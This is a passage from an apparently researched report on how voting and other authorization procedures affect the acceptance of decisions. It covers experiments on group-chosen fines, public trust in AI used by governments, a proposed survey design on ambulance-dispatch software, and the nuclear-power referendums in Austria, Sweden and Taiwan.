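In the bottom row, cooperation is 22 points higher where groups chose the fine than where the computer imposed it. That gap is a misleading measure of the effect of choosing, because groups that chose the fine contained more people who wanted it (76%, against 52% where it was imposed), and those people cooperated more under the fine. Comparing players who voted the same way solves this problem, because luck determined whether the computer counted their votes and how the strangers in their group had voted.

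Among the fine's supporters, 82% cooperated when the group had chosen it and 58% when the computer had imposed it. The gap stayed between 20 and 32 points in every later round. Opponents who had lost a vote were at first no more willing to cooperate than those the computer had overruled. This fits the Swedish finding that a vote does little to win over the losers, but only 17 opponents had lost a vote. Over the next few rounds, their cooperation was roughly 30 points higher than that of opponents the computer had overruled, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated.

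In Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment, groups that chose the fine cooperated 55 points more than groups that voted it down. The researchers attribute about 4 of those points to differences in who was in the groups, 36 to the fine itself, and 14 to the group's having chosen it. The fine was therefore about 40% more effective when the players had adopted it.

A vote also gives people information. If the group has adopted the fine, a player can infer that others probably want to cooperate, and may cooperate because of that. To check this, the researchers ran more sessions with 148 students and told each player whether at least two or at most two people in the group had voted for the fine. Among supporters who knew that at least two had voted for it, 62.5% cooperated when the computer imposed it, still well below 82%. The researchers attribute about a fifth of the original effect to information.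 This comparison is weaker than the main one because the two sets of sessions were three years apart.

The effect also appeared only among supporters with lower math scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Among them, 86% cooperated under a fine the group had chosen and 38% under one the computer had imposed. Among the higher scorers, the figures were 77% and 76%. Dal Bó and colleagues count this as more evidence against the information explanation, because they would expect the better reasoners to draw the inference. But most of the higher scorers already cooperated under the imposed fine, so a vote had less room to raise their cooperation.

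*The Democracy Effect* (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2019) proposes a simpler way to remove the effect of who voted for what. It takes the cooperation rates of supporters and opponents under a fine the group chose, and weights them by each side's share of all players. With the table's figures, that gives 0.53 × 82% + 0.47 × 41%, or about 63%. The rate for all players under an imposed fine is 50%, so about 13 of the original 22 points remain. This method does not require knowing how people voted in the groups whose votes did not count, as the journal version notes (Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei, 2024).

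The new method confirmed the effect in the 2010 data. The researchers also ran a new experiment in which people worked at a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort, and they found no effect of voting. The task was different, so this wasn't strictly a failed replication, and it may show when a vote matters. The fine in the first experiment worked only if players trusted each other, and a vote could give them a reason to, whereas the second experiment didn't require trust.

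By that reasoning, a referendum would not make people more tolerant of the ambulance software's mistakes, because those mistakes don't depend on what neighbors think of one another. A referendum could help if the technology depended on public cooperation, for example if the software worked well only when callers answered its questions fully.

Researchers could adapt the override to study the ambulance case. Groups would vote on whether to use software for a paid task, and the computer would ignore some votes. The software would later make the same costly mistake in every group that used it. Comparing people who had voted the same way would show whether choosing the software by vote changed their opinion of it.

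### Turnout, margin and result

People treat some votes as more binding than others. *Conditional legitimacy* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of the options people consider to measure how much each feature matters. Respondents considered imaginary referendums on European Union membership with different turnouts, majorities and results, and said whether the government should follow the result.

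Most people thought in general that the result of an EU referendum should be implemented, but the share ranged from nearly everyone to only a quarter, depending on the combination of turnout, majority size and outcome, according to the researchers' summary for the London School of Economics, *How turnout, majority size and outcome affect whether citizens think the result of an EU referendum should be implemented* (2019). When turnout is low and the majority is narrow, few people may have approved. If 45% of the electorate votes and 51% of them say yes, only 23% of the electorate has approved. If 80% vote and 60% say yes, 48% has approved. The Afghan program's rule that half the village must vote guarded against the first kind of result.

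Follow-up experiments found similar patterns elsewhere. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues' *Beyond the Ballot* found that margin and turnout also affected how legitimate a result seemed in seven European countries, and that people worried about false majorities. Arnesen's *The Wiggle Room of Majority Rule*, which reports experiments with 17,956 people in six countries, also found a bias toward the status quo. People need a more convincing vote to accept a change they don't want than to accept that things will stay as they are.

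These are reactions to imagined results. Marien and Kern (2017), in *The Winner Takes It All*, surveyed residents of a Belgian neighborhood that held a real local referendum and a comparison group that did not. Political support rose where there had been a vote, but the winners accounted for the gain. The pleasure of winning explains this better than the fairness of the procedure, which was the same for winners and losers.

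Losing can also make people think less of voting. Brummel (2020), in *'You Can't Always Get What You Want'*, found that losers' support for referendums fell in nearly all the cases studied, but found little evidence that winners' support rose. A referendum most needs to secure losers' consent, meaning the acceptance of a decision by people who wanted the opposite, and losing seems to weaken one of their reasons for accepting the result.

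### From a village to a country

Voting mattered more in the villages and the laboratory than in the Swedish experiments. Real stakes can't be the whole reason, because the Swedish school classes also decided about real money. Repeated contact within small groups can't be the whole reason either, because classmates also keep meeting each other.

The stakes for the losing side probably explain more. The villagers were choosing among several useful projects, and a hamlet that lost could hope for its own road another year. The Swedes mostly answered yes-or-no questions about values, where one side could win only if the other lost. The village ballots also replaced decisions by a small group of local leaders, who in Afghanistan had used their influence to favor themselves. A vote plausibly helps most where people distrust the usual decision-makers, though Olken found that villages where more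 people had felt unheard under the old process did not respond more to the vote. Income fits the results better, since Sweden is far richer than any of the Indonesian villages, and the gain in fairness had already disappeared in the richest of those villages.

The studies also measured different things. Swedes said whether they would accept a decision, Indonesians said whether they liked a project and would help build it, and the students at Brown chose whether to cooperate. Someone can be resigned to a decision and still not help carry it out, so a vote might increase people's willingness to help more than their willingness to comply.

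A national referendum on a technology, such as the ones several countries have held on nuclear power, would resemble the Swedish scenarios more than the village ballots. Millions of people, most of whom would never meet, would vote on a yes-or-no question. The winners could not easily make up for the losers' disappointment with a promise about next year, as neighbors can when one hamlet loses a village vote. Dal Bó and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to a state or a nation, and suggest they are more useful for villages, firms and academic departments.

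Approving a new technology is a change, while rejecting it usually leaves things as they are. If people react to a technology as they do to EU membership, the status quo bias could also make supporters more willing to accept a narrow rejection than opponents would be to accept a narrow approval. After a 52% to 48% approval on a low turnout, many opponents would think the government need not follow the result, even before the first accident.

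## Experiments in which people judge an AI system

None of the decisions in the experiments described so far involved AI. In some other experiments, AI makes a decision, such as how to divide a budget. In others, people decide something about AI, such as whether ambulance dispatchers may use it. Only the second kind is about authorization, so the first kind bears on it only indirectly. For example, someone could be glad that a referendum approved the dispatch software and still dislike having software choose which ambulance comes.

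Most of the experiments study AI as the decision-maker, but they show how much people care about who decides when AI is involved. A few also show how people react when a system makes a mistake.

### AI as the decision-maker

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, recruited 572 volunteers from a German research panel. Everyone read about 250 words on how the European Union divides its annual budget and saw the same pie chart of the result. One group read that EU politicians decided, as they do now. Another read that an AI system would decide alone, and the rest read that AI would make suggestions for the politicians to pass.

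The participants then rated the process and the decision on five-point scales. The table compares the versions with AI to the version in which politicians decided alone. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Rating | AI alone | AI suggests, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens had a say | −0.49* | −0.26* |
| The process was fair and appropriate | −0.35* | −0.07 |
| The process will achieve the EU's goals | −0.22* | −0.08 |
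| Acceptance of the decision | −0.35* | 0.03 |

People were less willing to accept the same budget when AI alone had set it. On the 0-to-1 scale used for the Swedish experiments, the difference is about 0.09, slightly more than the average gain of 0.06 from holding a vote. Acceptance did not fall measurably when politicians made the final decision. But each group had only about 190 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.2 of a point either way, so the study could have missed a small drop. The panel consisted of unpaid volunteers, 59% of whom had a university-level education.

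In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) used similar questions in a survey of 1,205 Germans about where to build wind turbines. In one version, a citizens' council chose suitable areas. In the other, an AI system proposed them, using technical and geographical data along with data on how well local people would accept the turbines. The regional authority had to approve the sites in both versions.

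Participants rated citizens' say in the decision 0.23 points higher on a five-point scale when there was a council. Their ratings of the fairness of the process, its chances of success and their acceptance of the decision did not differ measurably. The versions differed both in the use of AI and in whether citizens met to discuss the question, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of AI. The result is still informative about the council, which gave citizens a visible role without measurably changing acceptance. Acceptance was much more strongly related to participants' opinion of wind power, rising by 0.88 of a point for each extra point of support.

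The researchers also tested whether an emergency changes these judgments. Half of the participants read a quotation from Germany's economics minister, Robert Habeck, who described energy as a weapon in an economic conflict. The quotation had no significant effect on any rating. Governors and ministers often justify acting on their own authority by pointing to an emergency, so the result gives some reason to doubt that this argument persuades people. However, the survey took place in the summer of 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and even participants who had not read the quotation thought national security played some part in the decision.

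Participants in these two German studies knew nothing about how well the AI worked. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, gave that information to 2,143 people in the United Kingdom in a conjoint experiment. Respondents chose between two systems at a time for processing work visas or parking permits. The systems differed at random in cost, accuracy (80%, 90% or 99% of decisions correct), the right to appeal, how open the authorities were about the algorithm, and how much of the decision a human official made.

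Cost and accuracy mattered most to people. They also preferred systems that allowed appeals and had no private company behind them. They slightly preferred a larger human role for visas, and for parking permits where officials had little discretion. Where officials had wide discretion over parking permits, people wanted the human share to be no more than 25%. Involving an official usually did little to make a costly or inaccurate system more popular.

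Accuracy in this experiment is the closest equivalent in these studies to how a system behaves after it is authorized. A system that is 80% accurate gets one application in five wrong, compared with one in a hundred at 99%. But respondents learned the error rate before choosing, while the ambulance patient's neighbors learn about the fault from a death. People may accept a stated risk of error more easily than an error that harms a particular person.

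Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people respond to learning about the drawbacks of a system that otherwise works well. They showed 1,201 people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of tax administration, welfare payments and bail decisions. Some descriptions had officials doing the work as they do now, and others had AI doing it with clear benefits. On a seven-point scale, the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but also raised by 0.36 points people's sense that they were losing control.

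Other participants read about the same benefits along with one drawback. In one version the government came to depend on the AI, in another people could not fully contest its decisions, and in a third nobody could see how it reached them. Each drawback lowered trust below its level with human officials, and the sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4. Between 66% and 71% of these participants wanted the state to use less AI.

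These drawbacks are features of the arrangement, and nobody in the descriptions came to harm. Still, the results suggest that a governor could win trust by announcing a useful system, then lose that trust once people learned they couldn't challenge or remove the system.

### Experts, citizens and algorithms

Social media companies have tried several ways of deciding which posts to remove, and some of these resemble authorization procedures. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, compared four of them in a survey of 93 American Facebook users. The decision-maker was a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of ordinary users. Each participant saw four real posts on divisive subjects such as racism and vaccination, each with a randomly chosen decision to remove it or leave it up. The researchers told participants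 only afterward that the decisions were not real.

For each decision, participants answered five questions about whether they trusted the process, thought it fair and wanted Facebook to keep using it. The researchers added the answers into a score with a 20-point range. The expert panel scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 points higher than the jury. Agreement with the decision mattered much more, with scores about 7.4 points higher when participants agreed most strongly than when they disagreed most strongly.

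On a 0-to-1 scale, those differences are about 0.09 for the process and 0.37 for agreement, close to the averages in the Swedish experiments. The match is partly coincidence, because the questions differed and one of the five asked people directly whether they were satisfied with how the process had handled the decision.

Preferences among the procedures differed. Pan and colleagues had expected the jury to do best because it is the most democratic, but 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, while 25% valued the experts' training. People also distinguished impartiality from trustworthiness. About half named the algorithm as the most impartial of the four procedures, but a third named it as the least trustworthy.

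If a good procedure softened the reaction to a bad result, agreement with the decision should have mattered less under the experts than under the others. The estimate leaned slightly the other way, but with only 93 people it is too imprecise to provide much evidence about softening. The experts could have softened the reaction by more than a point or sharpened it by more than two.

A vignette experiment in China had a different result for oversight by experts. The researchers asked 978 people to imagine that a city used AI to calculate their welfare payment, with staff confirming the amount. The scenarios varied in who had to answer for mistakes (the AI system, its developers or the officials who operated it) and who held them to account (political leaders, experts or citizens). People had the most trust in arrangements where officials answered for mistakes and citizens held them to account.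 On a seven-point scale, trust was 0.12 points higher with citizens as overseers than with political leaders, and 0.18 points higher than with experts.

The Chinese researchers suggest that people in China see experts as close to the government and so unlikely to protect their interests. The difference in task may also matter, because Pan and colleagues asked who should make a difficult judgment, while the Chinese researchers asked who should oversee the people making it. People might think experts are well suited to making the judgment but not to overseeing it. If so, they may want an agency to license the ambulance software and still want citizens to have a say in investigating the death.

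The differences in China were also very small, and no version contained a mistake. The researchers think the effects would be larger after a real failure, which is plausible but untested.

### Losing to the majority

*AI and Collective Decisions* also describes an experiment in which AI helped run a vote among 181 American workers. They voted on three proposals, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Some had first given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system about their lives and opinions. Some also used a display that placed other participants along a line by their predicted views and let users listen to clips of them explaining their experiences. The rest only voted. Everyone learned that the decision had gone against them, however they had voted.

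According to *AI and Collective Decisions*, hearing from the people who had supposedly outvoted them raised losers' trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and their understanding of how the group had decided by 0.77. Their willingness to abide by the decision rose less, by 0.34, which fell just short of statistical significance.

People who had given an interview felt more heard, by about half a standard deviation, but the display raised their trust by only about 0.18, compared with 0.71 for people who had not given one. The researchers suggest that the interviewed people felt more invested in the process and so reacted more strongly to losing, which is what the frustration effect would predict. However, each version had fewer than 50 people, and this was one of many comparisons.

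### When the algorithm gets it wrong

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, come close to varying both a procedure and how an AI system behaves. They recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers read that the site was trying out an algorithm to decide who would earn its "Masters" qualification, which opens up better-paid work. The researchers then randomly told each worker that they had passed or failed.

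The descriptions of the algorithm also varied. In some it made similar numbers of mistakes for different demographic groups, and in others it was clearly biased against some groups. They also differed in how the algorithm was developed, including whether the work was outsourced and how open the developers were about it.

Workers who passed thought the algorithm fairer than workers who failed did, and passing or failing affected their ratings more than bias did. Bias lowered the ratings more when the developers had outsourced the work or had been more open about it. Perhaps a detailed account makes a fault more vivid, or leads people to expect that somebody should have noticed it. An agency that publishes its test results could face the same problem after an accident. The finding on openness fits better with the prediction that a careful procedure makes people more disappointed by a failure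 than with the prediction that it softens their reaction.

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, varied how companies governed their algorithms and whether the outcome was good or bad. People judged decisions with good outcomes to be more legitimate. Common safeguards, such as notices and impact statements, generally did not make decisions seem more legitimate. The right to appeal, a stronger safeguard, could do so when the outcome was bad.

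The right to appeal also raised acceptance in Horvath and colleagues' permit experiment, and Wuttke and colleagues found that trust fell when people could not contest decisions. All three results fit Leventhal's view that people look for a way to correct mistakes. They suggest that, after the ambulance death, people may care less about who approved the software than about whether anyone can withdraw the approval. An agency can usually suspend a license and a governor can reverse an order, but undoing a referendum may take another referendum.

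Researchers also disagree about whether people forgive software's mistakes less easily than human ones. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people quickly lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than a person. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin varied both the errors and the safeguards in public policy decisions. Lünich and colleagues report that human mistakes damaged legitimacy more than algorithmic ones in that study. Both findings could be true, because a mistake may convince people that a program will fail again without convincing them that the authority had no right to use it. An experiment on authorization therefore needs separate questions about the software and about whoever approved it.

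### AI as the thing decided on

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

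People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. They also preferred governments to companies and international to national rules, but each of these preferences was only about a quarter as large. For AI at work, people had no clear preference between governments and companies, and in Brazil they slightly preferred companies.

Respondents cared more about what the rules would aim for than about who would make them. This resembles the finding that outcomes matter more than procedures, although aims are not outcomes, and respondents didn't learn what any AI system went on to do. The experiment doesn't separate the three procedures, because "government" could mean a legislature, an agency or a president, and a referendum was not an option. Lundgren and Tallberg expect opinions to change as people gain experience of AI, as views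 on regulating nuclear energy have shifted after prominent events.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary both how a public authority authorized an AI system and what the system did afterward. Researchers could run one with existing methods. The ambulance software would suit such an experiment because people can easily understand its purpose and its failure.

The experiment would need two surveys. In the first, researchers would ask participants whether they want their state to use AI to dispatch ambulances, how strongly they feel, and whether they see it as a question of right and wrong. Participants would then read that the state has approved the software by referendum, agency license or governor's order, with the procedure chosen at random. They would rate how fair the decision was and estimate how often the software would make a serious mistake.

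A few weeks later, the same people would read a news report set eight months after the approval. In half of the reports, the software sends a crew unusually quickly and the patient lives. In the other half, it sends the crew to the wrong town and the patient dies. Participants would then rate the software, the decision to adopt it, the body that approved it and the company that made it. They would also divide 100 points of blame or credit among those involved and say whether the state should switch the software off.

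The state has to approve the software in every version, because otherwise participants would have nothing to judge later. This means that only participants who wanted the software get the outcome they wanted. Researchers can't randomly assign people's wishes, so differences between supporters and opponents could have causes other than winning or losing. But they can compare the three procedures within each group, because they randomly assign which procedure each person reads about.

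If only the agency version mentions a year of tests, people may trust the software more because of the tests, whoever ordered them. The German wind-turbine study had a similar problem, since its versions differed in more than the use of AI. Researchers could say in every version that the software passed the same tests to isolate the effect of who decided, but this would remove much of the reason for involving an agency. A second set of versions that leaves out the tests would measure the effect of each procedure as people normally understand it.

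Researchers should also check attention before they assign anyone to a version, as Wuttke and colleagues did. In the Chinese experiment, the researchers dropped 578 of the 1,672 recruits because they could not correctly say who was answerable to whom in the scenario they had just read. If some versions are harder to follow than others, dropping people after they have read one leaves groups that no longer match.

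A survey can't reproduce the feeling of having cast a vote. The laboratory design in which a computer sometimes overrides the group's vote would do this better, but recruiting enough people for it would be much harder.

### How many people it would need

Suppose the ratings run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is an assumption. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between two procedures at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people needed for each procedure is

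*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 / 0.05)² ≈ 565.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The factor of 2 is there because the comparison involves two averages, each with its own random error.

This is enough to show that people rate the software differently after a referendum than after a governor's order. Softening and sharpening, however, are claims about how much the ratings fall when the software fails. To test them, researchers must compare the fall under one procedure with the fall under another. That comparison uses four averages, so the factor of 2 becomes 4 and each cell needs about 1,130 people. An experiment with two procedures and two outcomes has four cells and needs about 4,500 people. With three procedures, it has six cells and needs about 6,800.

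Comparing three procedures also creates three chances of a false positive. A simple correction that divides the 5% significance level by three raises the required sample to about 1,500 people per cell, or 9,000 in all.

The study needs more people if it also accounts for their prior wishes. To detect the same difference separately among supporters and opponents, the researchers need the full sample from each group. Without the correction, that means about 13,600 people if opinion is evenly split. If only 30% of people oppose the software, the researchers need to recruit about 22,600 people at random to find enough opponents. The first survey helps because it lets them ask a short question about the software and then invite equal numbers from each side.

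The standard deviation of 0.3 looks reasonable, perhaps a little high. In Starke and Lünich's EU budget experiment, acceptance had a standard deviation of 1.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a standard deviation of 0.26, the four-cell design needs about 3,500 people instead of 4,500.

The assumed difference of 0.05 is a bigger worry because it may be too large. It is close to the average effect of a vote in the Swedish experiments, but the effect in the national check was only 0.024, and an interaction could easily be smaller than the main effect. Halving the difference to 0.025 would quadruple the required sample to about 18,000 people for two procedures.

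Even so, the study is affordable. Wuttke and colleagues paid participants £0.90 for a survey of about six and a half minutes. At that rate, surveying 6,800 people twice would cost around £12,000, plus platform fees and the cost of extra recruits to replace people who skip the second survey. Lundgren and Tallberg have already surveyed twice as many people in one study.

### What each prediction expects

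The key quantity is the difference between people's ratings of the software after it saves the patient and after the patient dies. The figures below are invented to show the patterns, on the assumption that people think the agency's decision is fairer than the governor's.

| Prediction | Gap after agency license | Gap after governor's order | Division of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair procedure softens the reaction | 0.30 | 0.35 | Either way |
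| A careful procedure sharpens it | 0.40 | 0.35 | Either way |
| The procedure shifts the blame | 0.35 | 0.35 | Differs |
| The procedure makes no difference | 0.35 | 0.35 | The same |

Softening depends on people seeing a difference in fairness, so the researchers should check the fairness ratings from the first survey before comparing any gaps. If participants thought a governor's order was as fair as an agency license, equal gaps would not show whether softening occurs. The effect should also be largest among opponents of the software, since most of the evidence for softening comes from people who did not get what they wanted.

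If disappointment widens the gap after an agency license, the effect should appear mainly among supporters, whose hopes were higher, and should depend on how many mistakes people expected. Disappointment is a likely explanation if people expect fewer mistakes after an agency license and those who expected the fewest turn against the software most. If expectations are the same under all three procedures, a larger gap after the agency license must have some other cause.

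If the procedure shifts the blame, participants should divide the 100 points differently after different procedures. They might give the governor 50 points after an order, but give the agency 35 after a license and leave more for the company. After a referendum, "yes" voters should blame the company more than "no" voters do. Researchers would have to ask about anger separately, because participants always assign 100 points in total, no matter how angry they are.

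A statistically insignificant result would not be enough to show that the procedure makes no difference. But with 1,130 people per cell, the margin of error on the comparison of gaps is about 0.035, so a result near zero would rule out all but small effects. The two surveys could also test a more specific prediction of Skitka's theory, that after the death, people who see the question as a moral one will lower their ratings of how fair the decision was, whichever procedure they read about, even though nothing about the decision has changed.

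The ratings might also fit none of the four predictions. People might rate the software 0.05 higher after a referendum than after a governor's order, whether the patient lives or dies. The death would then lower ratings by the same amount in both cases, so the referendum would not have softened the reaction to it. But the higher rating after a death could still decide whether the state keeps using the software. If the researchers tested only the version in which the patient dies, they would mistake this general increase for a softer reaction to the death.

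## Nuclear power and carbon storage: voted on, licensed or imposed

The experiments described so far followed people for between an hour and about a year. Some national votes on nuclear power took place more than forty years ago, and the disputes continued long afterwards. This longer record makes it easier to see whether a vote settles an argument over a risky technology and whether later events reopen it.

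### Austria: a finished plant that never ran

Austria's main parties, employers and unions agreed on nuclear power in the 1960s with little public argument. In the early 1970s, more than half the people living around Zwentendorf, the site of the first plant, favored it and over 30% were indifferent, according to Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, a history of the dispute. In 1976 the government sent experts to public meetings around the country to calm growing doubts. Opponents filled the halls and, with the national press watching, accused the experts of working for the nuclear lobby.

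By 1978 the plant was ready, but the opposition People's Party would not share responsibility for starting it. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who had resisted a referendum, now called one so that his Social Democrats would not have to decide alone. This is the kind of delegation that the blame prediction describes, although Kreisky undid some of it by hinting that he might resign if he lost. That may have given some of his opponents a reason to vote against the plant whatever they thought of it.

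On November 5, 1978, 50.5% voted against starting the plant, a margin of about 30,000 votes, although polls had predicted a comfortable "yes". Turnout was 64.1%, so the "no" voters made up 32% of the electorate. In Vorarlberg, in the far west, where people had already fought a planned Swiss reactor just over the border, 84.4% voted "no". In Burgenland, in the east, 59.8% voted "yes". In general, support for nuclear power rose with distance from a nuclear site.

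At first the vote seemed to settle the question. All the parties in parliament accepted the result, and in December they unanimously banned nuclear power generation. Kreisky offered his party his resignation but stayed on, and in May 1979 he won the Social Democrats' best result since the war. There was no sign that voters blamed him for an expensive plant that would never run, though the ban had also kept the subject out of the campaign.

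Bayer reports that polls then showed a clear shift toward nuclear power in the early 1980s. The unions led a fairly successful petition for it in 1980, while a rival petition against it fell short of expectations. The owners had only mothballed the plant, and both big parties had said that it would take another referendum to reverse the first.

In March 1985 the Social Democrats asked parliament for that second referendum. One of their members argued that more than 350 reactors were running around the world and nothing catastrophic had happened anywhere. The motion received 91 votes to 90, far short of the two-thirds it needed. According to *after the referendum*, a page on the plant's website, the plant's shareholders agreed the same month to liquidate the company, after total costs of 14 billion schillings (about €1 billion).

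Thirteen months later a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded. Within days of learning how bad the accident was, leading politicians from both big parties declared the Zwentendorf project over. They included Fred Sinowatz, the chancellor who had wanted the second vote. Bayer concludes that the accident ended the controversy and that Austrians later remembered the referendum as the moment the country turned against nuclear power.

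The 1978 vote therefore didn't change many minds for long, but it made the plant harder for politicians to start. Kreisky's party had enough seats in 1978 to start it alone. After the referendum, neither a governing majority nor favorable polls were enough. If the rules had been looser in 1985, Austria might have been running its first reactor when fallout from Chernobyl arrived.

### Sweden: three ways to phase out

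Sweden held a referendum on March 23, 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. All three options on the ballot would have eventually ended the country's use of nuclear power.

| Option | What it proposed | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use at most 12 reactors, then phase them out as jobs and welfare allowed | 18.9% |
| 2 | Almost the same text, plus public ownership of nuclear plants and other measures | 39.1% |
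| 3 | No expansion, and close the six running reactors within ten years | 38.7% |
| Blank | | 3.3% |

Turnout was 75.6%. Options 1 and 2 were separate mainly because the conservative Moderate Party would not support the public ownership clause, so the result can be read in several ways. Option 2 beat option 3 by less than half a percentage point, 58% of voters accepted a program of up to 12 reactors, and about 97% voted for some kind of phase-out. The referendum was advisory, so parliament had to decide what the result meant.

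Parliament set 2010 as the end date, and the number of reactors doubled to 12 by 1985. The Chernobyl accident then spread fallout over parts of Sweden, and opinion turned sharply against nuclear power before drifting back over the following years. Policy followed a similar course. In 1988 parliament decided to close two reactors in the mid-1990s, and in 1991 the main parties dropped that plan. In 1997 they also dropped the 2010 date but agreed to close the two reactors at Barsebäck, which shut in 1999 and 2005. In 2010 parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors, and the government that took office in 2022 set out to build more.

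Swedish politicians did all this without a second referendum. Austrian politicians treated their referendum result as something only the voters could undo, even though it was closer and turnout was lower. The wording of the Swedish ballot probably explains part of the difference. A phase-out that depends on jobs and welfare leaves a government far more room than the question "should this plant start?" The Swedish result also required later governments to close profitable plants, while the Austrian result required no action. Swedish policy ended up closest to option 1, which had received the fewest votes.

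The Swedish case is fairly close to the ambulance example, because voters had accepted the reactors and then saw a frightening failure of the same general technology. Many of them turned against nuclear power despite having voted. But the reactor that exploded was a Soviet one of a different design, and Swedes could reasonably have thought that the explosion was weak evidence about the safety of their own.

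### Taiwan: four votes in eight years

Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party has opposed nuclear power since its founding in 1986. Its main rival, the Kuomintang, built all three of the island's nuclear plants, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *From "Nuclear-Free Homeland" to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026). After winning power in 2016, the Democratic Progressive Party passed a law to phase out nuclear power by 2025.

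In November 2018 voters repealed that law. But two months later the economics minister ruled out restarting any plant or extending its life, partly because of "strong public objection". In 2021 voters rejected a proposal to finish a fourth plant, by 52.8% to 47.2%. The last reactor, at Maanshan, closed in May 2025 when its license expired.

Three months later, on August 23, 2025, Taiwan voted on whether Maanshan should keep operating once the authorities confirmed there were no safety concerns. *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold*, from World Nuclear News, reported that 74% of valid votes were in favor but the proposal still failed. Under Taiwanese law, the "yes" votes must outnumber the "no" votes and amount to at least a quarter of the electorate. About 4.34 million people voted "yes", or 21.7% of the 20 million eligible, which was about 660,000 too few. Turnout was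 29.5%, and about 34% would have been enough with the same split of opinion.

A poll taken earlier that month suggests that the 74% was close to public opinion, even though a rule like this gives opponents little reason to vote when they expect the "yes" side to miss the threshold. The poll used the same wording as the ballot and found 66% in agreement and 22% against, which is 75% support among people with an opinion. Even supporters of the governing party were split almost evenly.

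Both sides had mixed reactions to the result. The National Nuclear Abolition Action Platform, in *Referendum to restart the Maanshan Nuclear Power Plant rejected*, called the result unrepresentative because of the low turnout, although its side had won. The chairman of the party that proposed the vote thanked the more than four million people who voted "yes". President Lai Ching-te said that everyone should respect the outcome, but that nuclear safety was a scientific question that "cannot be fully resolved in a single referendum". He asked the regulator to write rules for a safety review and the state power company, Taipower, to begin inspections.

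Seven months later Lai said that two of the closed plants met the conditions for a restart, and Taipower applied to restart Maanshan within the week. There had been no accident or vote in the meantime. AFP's *Taiwan leader says two nuclear power plants 'meet conditions' to restart* (2026) notes as background that the island depends on imported fuel, at a time when conflict in the Middle East had unsettled supplies. Lai's announcement stunned environmental groups that had long supported his party's policy, according to Focus Taiwan's *'Non-nuclear' homeland revisited*. By September the regulator had finished reviewing the plan. Taipei Times' *KMT calls for DPP apology over nuclear power U-turn* (2026) reports that when the Kuomintang demanded an apology for the phase-out, a leader of the governing party replied that voters would decide the matter in a November referendum.

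The Kuomintang and its ally had put that referendum on the ballot. It asked whether people supported using nuclear power to revitalize the economy and abolishing the "nuclear-free homeland" policy. According to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026), preliminary results showed 62% in favor and 38% against. The "yes" votes made up 37% of the electorate, well over the required 25%.

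The proposal failed in 2025 but passed in 2026 with a share in favor 12 points lower, because turnout was higher. The 2026 vote took place alongside local elections, and turnout reached 62.8%, according to Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026). In 2021 voters had narrowly rejected holding referendums alongside elections, but a 2025 change to the law restored the option.

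There were about 3.09 million more "yes" votes and 3.05 million more "no" votes than in 2025, so the additional votes split almost evenly. Perhaps the people who stayed at home in 2025 were less keen on nuclear power than those who voted. The 2025 question also made a restart depend on a finding that the plant was safe, while the later question did not mention safety. Some people may support nuclear power only if experts have checked the plant first, in which case they wanted both a vote and a review by the agency. The results can't separate these explanations.

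It is also unclear how much deliberation preceded the second vote. In ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026), political scientist Wei-hao Huang said he barely saw the issue in the campaign and thought the Kuomintang had used it to bring out its own voters.

The vote alone does not restart the plant. Taipower must still carry out safety inspections and the regulator must approve them, and a minister has said the plant could reopen as soon as 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026). The cabinet says it will respect the result but will allow nuclear power only if the plants are safe, there is a solution for the waste, and society has reached a consensus. The last condition is odd after a 62% vote, and it leaves the government to judge whether a consensus exists.

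Taiwan's government has twice departed from the formal result of a referendum. It kept closing reactors after voters had repealed the phase-out, and it began reopening one after a vote to reopen it had failed. In both cases, the regulator's procedures and the government's view of the energy supply mattered more than the referendum result.

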